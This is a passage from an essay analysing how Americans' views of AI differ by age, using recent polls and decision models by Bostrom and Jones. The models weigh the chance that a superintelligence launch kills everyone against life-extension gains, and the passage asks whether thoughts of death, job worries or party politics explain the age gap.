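|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots (Pew) | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Expects AI to affect society negatively over 20 years (Pew) | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| Expects AI to affect society positively over 20 years (Pew) | 14% | 17% | 18% | 15% |
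| Expects AI to affect medical research positively over 10 years (Annenberg) | 43% | 55% | 63% | 63% |

Older people are less negative than younger people in Pew's survey partly because more of them are unsure. Excluding unsure respondents cuts the gap between the youngest and oldest groups from 13 points to about eight.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. The share of this age group with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year.

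Younger people were more positive in other surveys. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), they trusted AI more than older people did. In YouGov's May poll, 33% of under-30s were optimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 19% of people aged 45 to 64, though pessimists outnumbered optimists in every age group. Some of these results are compatible, because a person can trust a chatbot to answer a question and still expect AI to harm society. But YouGov's question about long-term effects is similar to Pew's question about society, and the two polls had different age patterns.

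Katz, Abdelgawad and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Shaping Perceptions of AI Tools Among a Nationally Representative Sample*, asked 500 American adults about generative AI (AI that produces text or images) at work. Age was closely linked to the benefits and risks they perceived. According to a summary on the website of Prolific, which supplied the participants, older people saw more benefits and fewer risks. The abstract reports only that older people were more likely to agree strongly with certain statements "in some cases". Older people who answer online surveys for money are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age, so the older participants may be unusually positive about AI.

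Polls also give conflicting results on which age groups most expect AI to cut jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic. CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. Gallup's results are closer to CBS's, with 75% of under-30s and 84% of people aged 45 to 59 expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs.

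### Whether thoughts of death explain the age gap

One possible explanation for age differences in opinions about AI has problems at each step. The explanation is that older people think about death more, and that thinking about death changes attitudes to risk or technology, and therefore opinions about AI.

Findings are mixed on whether older people think about death more than younger people do. The large replications mostly found that reminders of death did not change attitudes. The theory also does not predict whether a reminder would make someone keener on new technology or warier of it.

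Even under generous assumptions, reminders of death are not enough to explain YouGov's age gap. Suppose that 64% of people would say AI is moving too fast if they were not thinking about death, and that opinions about speed follow a bell curve. Suppose also that old age works like a permanent reminder of death and moves everybody towards caution by 0.17 standard deviations, Schimmack's estimate for the older literature. Then about 70% of older people would say "too fast". Reaching YouGov's 79% would take a shift of about 0.45 standard deviations, more than the 0.37 that Chen and colleagues recommend assuming. Pew found almost no age gap.

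### Having less time to wait

Older people could have a reason to want faster AI that does not depend on fear or reminders of death. If advanced AI leads to treatments that greatly extend life, people with few years left have the most to lose from a delay.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this case about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching now rather than never increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which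 means x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

The economist Charles Jones reaches a related conclusion in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) without assuming such long lives. He calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept in return for AI's benefits. Under one common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, the limit is 4.9% if AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.1%, because the benefit a person can get from consumption has a ceiling. If AI brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate, the limit is 29%. Jones explains that longer lives and the risk of extinction are "in the same units", since both concern survival.

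Jones gives everyone the same death rate, so his model doesn't distinguish between old and young people. Adding age makes a large difference. In rich countries, roughly 99% of 25-year-olds and 40% of 80-year-olds live another ten years. Halving their death rates would raise those figures to about 99.5% and 63%. In exchange for that improvement, someone who cared only about being alive in ten years would accept an immediate risk of death of up to about 0.5% at 25 and 37% at 80.

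Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, old, sick or poor people should prefer an earlier launch than comfortable and secure people should. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also finds that people who care about their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity.

### A ten-year delay at 25 and at 80

Suppose that a ten-year delay would make superintelligence safer. For someone who cares only about living to benefit from it, the choice depends on three probabilities: s, the chance that she survives the ten years; the present risk, that a launch today would kill everyone; and the later risk, that a launch in ten years would. If the launch happens today, her chance of benefiting is 1 − present risk. If it happens in ten years, she must survive the wait and the launch must go well. She should therefore prefer the delay if

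s × (1 − later risk) > 1 − present risk.

Suppose the risk is 20% now and 5% later. A 25-year-old then has an 80% chance of benefiting from a launch now and about a 94% chance (0.99 × 0.95) from a later one, so she should prefer to wait. An 80-year-old also has an 80% chance now, but only a 38% chance (0.40 × 0.95) later, so she should prefer the launch now. The table shows how high the present risk must be for each person to prefer the delay.

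| Risk if launched in ten years | 25-year-old prefers delay if the present risk is above | 80-year-old prefers delay if the present risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 60% |
| 5% | 6% | 62% |
| 10% | 11% | 64% |
| 20% | 21% | 68% |

If ten more years of work removed the danger completely, the 80-year-old should still prefer an immediate launch unless it had more than a 60% chance of killing everyone. The 25-year-old should wait for almost any improvement in safety.

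The disagreement is smaller over short delays. An 80-year-old has about a 94% chance of surviving one year. If a year's work would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, waiting would give her an 85% chance of benefiting, compared with 80% for an immediate launch. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after researchers have a finished system to study, so he often recommends pausing then for months or a few years.

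Bostrom's model also lets a person choose the date. His equations imply that she should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is her yearly death rate now, m₁ is her yearly death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Suppose that r is about 0.14 a year, which would cut a 20% risk to 5% in ten years. A person with 54 years left, like the average 25-year-old, should launch when the risk reaches about 11%, after roughly four years. A person with nine years left, like the average 80-year-old, should accept 44%, so she should launch a 20% risk at once. Bostrom's model assumes a constant death rate. Since a real 25-year-old is much less likely to die in the next decade than in a later one, she should wait longer than four years.

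### Years of waiting, grandchildren and doubtful benefits

The ten-year calculation leaves out the years a person lives while waiting. An 80-year-old can expect to live about seven of the next ten years, and she would lose those years if an immediate launch went wrong. Let L be the number of years she would live after a successful launch. With the same risks as before, launching now gives her 0.80 × L years on average, and waiting gives her 7 + 0.38 × L. Waiting is better if L is less than about 17 years. The case for hurrying is therefore strong if superintelligence would let her live for centuries, but she would do better to wait if it would only let her live to 95.

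It also matters how soon the treatments arrive. If they reached patients ten years after a launch, only 40% of 80-year-olds would live to receive them, and her chance of benefiting from an immediate launch would fall from 80% to 32%. Doubt about whether AI will extend life at all would not change her preference, because a 50% chance of success halves both sides of the inequality. But it would make the expected gain smaller relative to the years she would be risking.

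Many older people also care about their families. Suppose an 80-year-old has 25-year-old grandchildren and values each one's chance of benefiting as much as her own. Waiting lowers her chance by 42 percentage points and raises each grandchild's by about 14. With four grandchildren, she should prefer to wait.

Bostrom accepts this but points out that young people love their parents and grandparents, which gives them a reason to want an earlier launch. He thinks the two effects roughly cancel out for the population as a whole. But one makes the old more patient and the other makes the young less patient, so family ties could bring the two groups' views closer together even if their private interests were far apart.

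The calculation counts extinction only as one's own death. A reader discussing *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected that ordinary people also want the world not to end and to live in a world they understand. Jones acknowledges that many people see a 10% chance of human extinction as worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although the risk to each individual is the same.

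### What people should want and what they do want

The self-interest argument concerns what people should want if they have certain goals and beliefs, so it is not evidence of what they actually want. Bostrom makes this point himself, noting that people may disagree about how dangerous AI is, care about future generations, misjudge their interests or give answers that sound respectable.

The polls give little sign that older people reason this way. If they did, they should be more likely than younger people to say that AI is moving too slowly, and less likely to say it is moving too fast. YouGov found that older people were more likely to say too fast, and Pew found almost no difference by age. AP-NORC's result and young people's greater opposition to data centres fit the argument better, but both have other possible explanations.

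Older Americans seem to accept part of the argument, since 63% of them expect AI to benefit medical research, compared with 43% of adults under 30. But "medical research" may not make them think of living for centuries, and in Pew's 2013 survey, adults over 50 were less interested than younger adults in treatments that would let them live to 120. People may also not connect a question about the pace of AI with their own lifespan.

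Beliefs about risk can outweigh age. In *Full speed ahead*, a response to Bostrom, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent and worries that, at 58, he may die in an AI catastrophe before he is 65. Waiting could serve his self-interest. About nine in ten 58-year-olds in rich countries live another ten years, so if a ten-year delay cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, it would raise his chance of benefiting from AI from 80% to about 86%.

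A pollster could test the argument directly by asking people to choose between launching now with a 20% risk and launching in ten years with a 5% risk. The pollster could also ask how long they expect to live, to see whether time horizon matters beyond age. Half the respondents could be told to assume that a successful launch would let them live in good health for centuries. If older people chose the early launch more often only in that half, self-interest would explain their answers to such questions well, but not their answers to Pew's.

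### Familiarity, work, politics and events

Familiarity might make people more comfortable with AI, and CBS News suggests this is one reason younger people are less likely to expect job losses. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users of AI expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. But people who like AI are more likely to use it, so their use may result from their attitudes. Familiarity also cannot explain why under-30s expect more harm from AI than people over 65, who use it far less.

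Worry about jobs is a better explanation for that. YouGov found that 60% of under-30s were at least somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families relied on, compared with 51% of all adults. Among people who were very worried, 74% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 35% of those who were not worried at all. Retired people have less to fear from job losses, and 73% of those aged 65 or over in Annenberg's spring survey were not working.

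However, the youngest workers were not the most worried. Among people with jobs in the Annenberg survey, about 33% of under-30s worried about losing their job or some of their hours, compared with 48% of those aged 30 to 49, 40% of those aged 50 to 64, and about 31% of the small number of older workers. Yet in Pew's survey, the 30-to-49 group was less negative than under-30s about AI's effect on society, so worry about one's own job cannot be the whole explanation.

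In some polls, views on the pace of AI development differ more by party than by age. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The gap may partly reflect views of President Trump, who has opposed slowing AI down. If younger people are more often Democrats, this gap would make them seem warier of AI, but probably only slightly. For example, if Democrats made up 60% of the young and 45% of the old, with Republicans making up the rest, party differences alone would produce an age gap of about three points.

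Annenberg found an equally wide party gap on regulation, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying the government had done too little. In YouGov's May poll, the party gap on the speed of AI development was only nine points, smaller than the gap between the youngest and oldest adults.

A lasting difference between generations cannot explain the recent changes. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026. Only about two of the twelve birth years in that age group are replaced in two years, so most of the rise must have come from people changing their minds. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) shows a similar trend in a June survey. Gizmodo reports that 55% of under-30s in that survey were more concerned than excited about AI, while people aged 50 to 64 moved in the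 opposite direction from everyone else.

Older people can change their minds quickly too. Support for local data centres among people aged 65 or over fell from 33% to 17% between the two Annenberg surveys, which were four months apart, and 93% of the people in the first survey also took part in the second. Their time horizons hardly shortened in that time, and there is no reason to think their fear of death changed much. News coverage, electricity bills or local disputes are more likely to have caused the fall.
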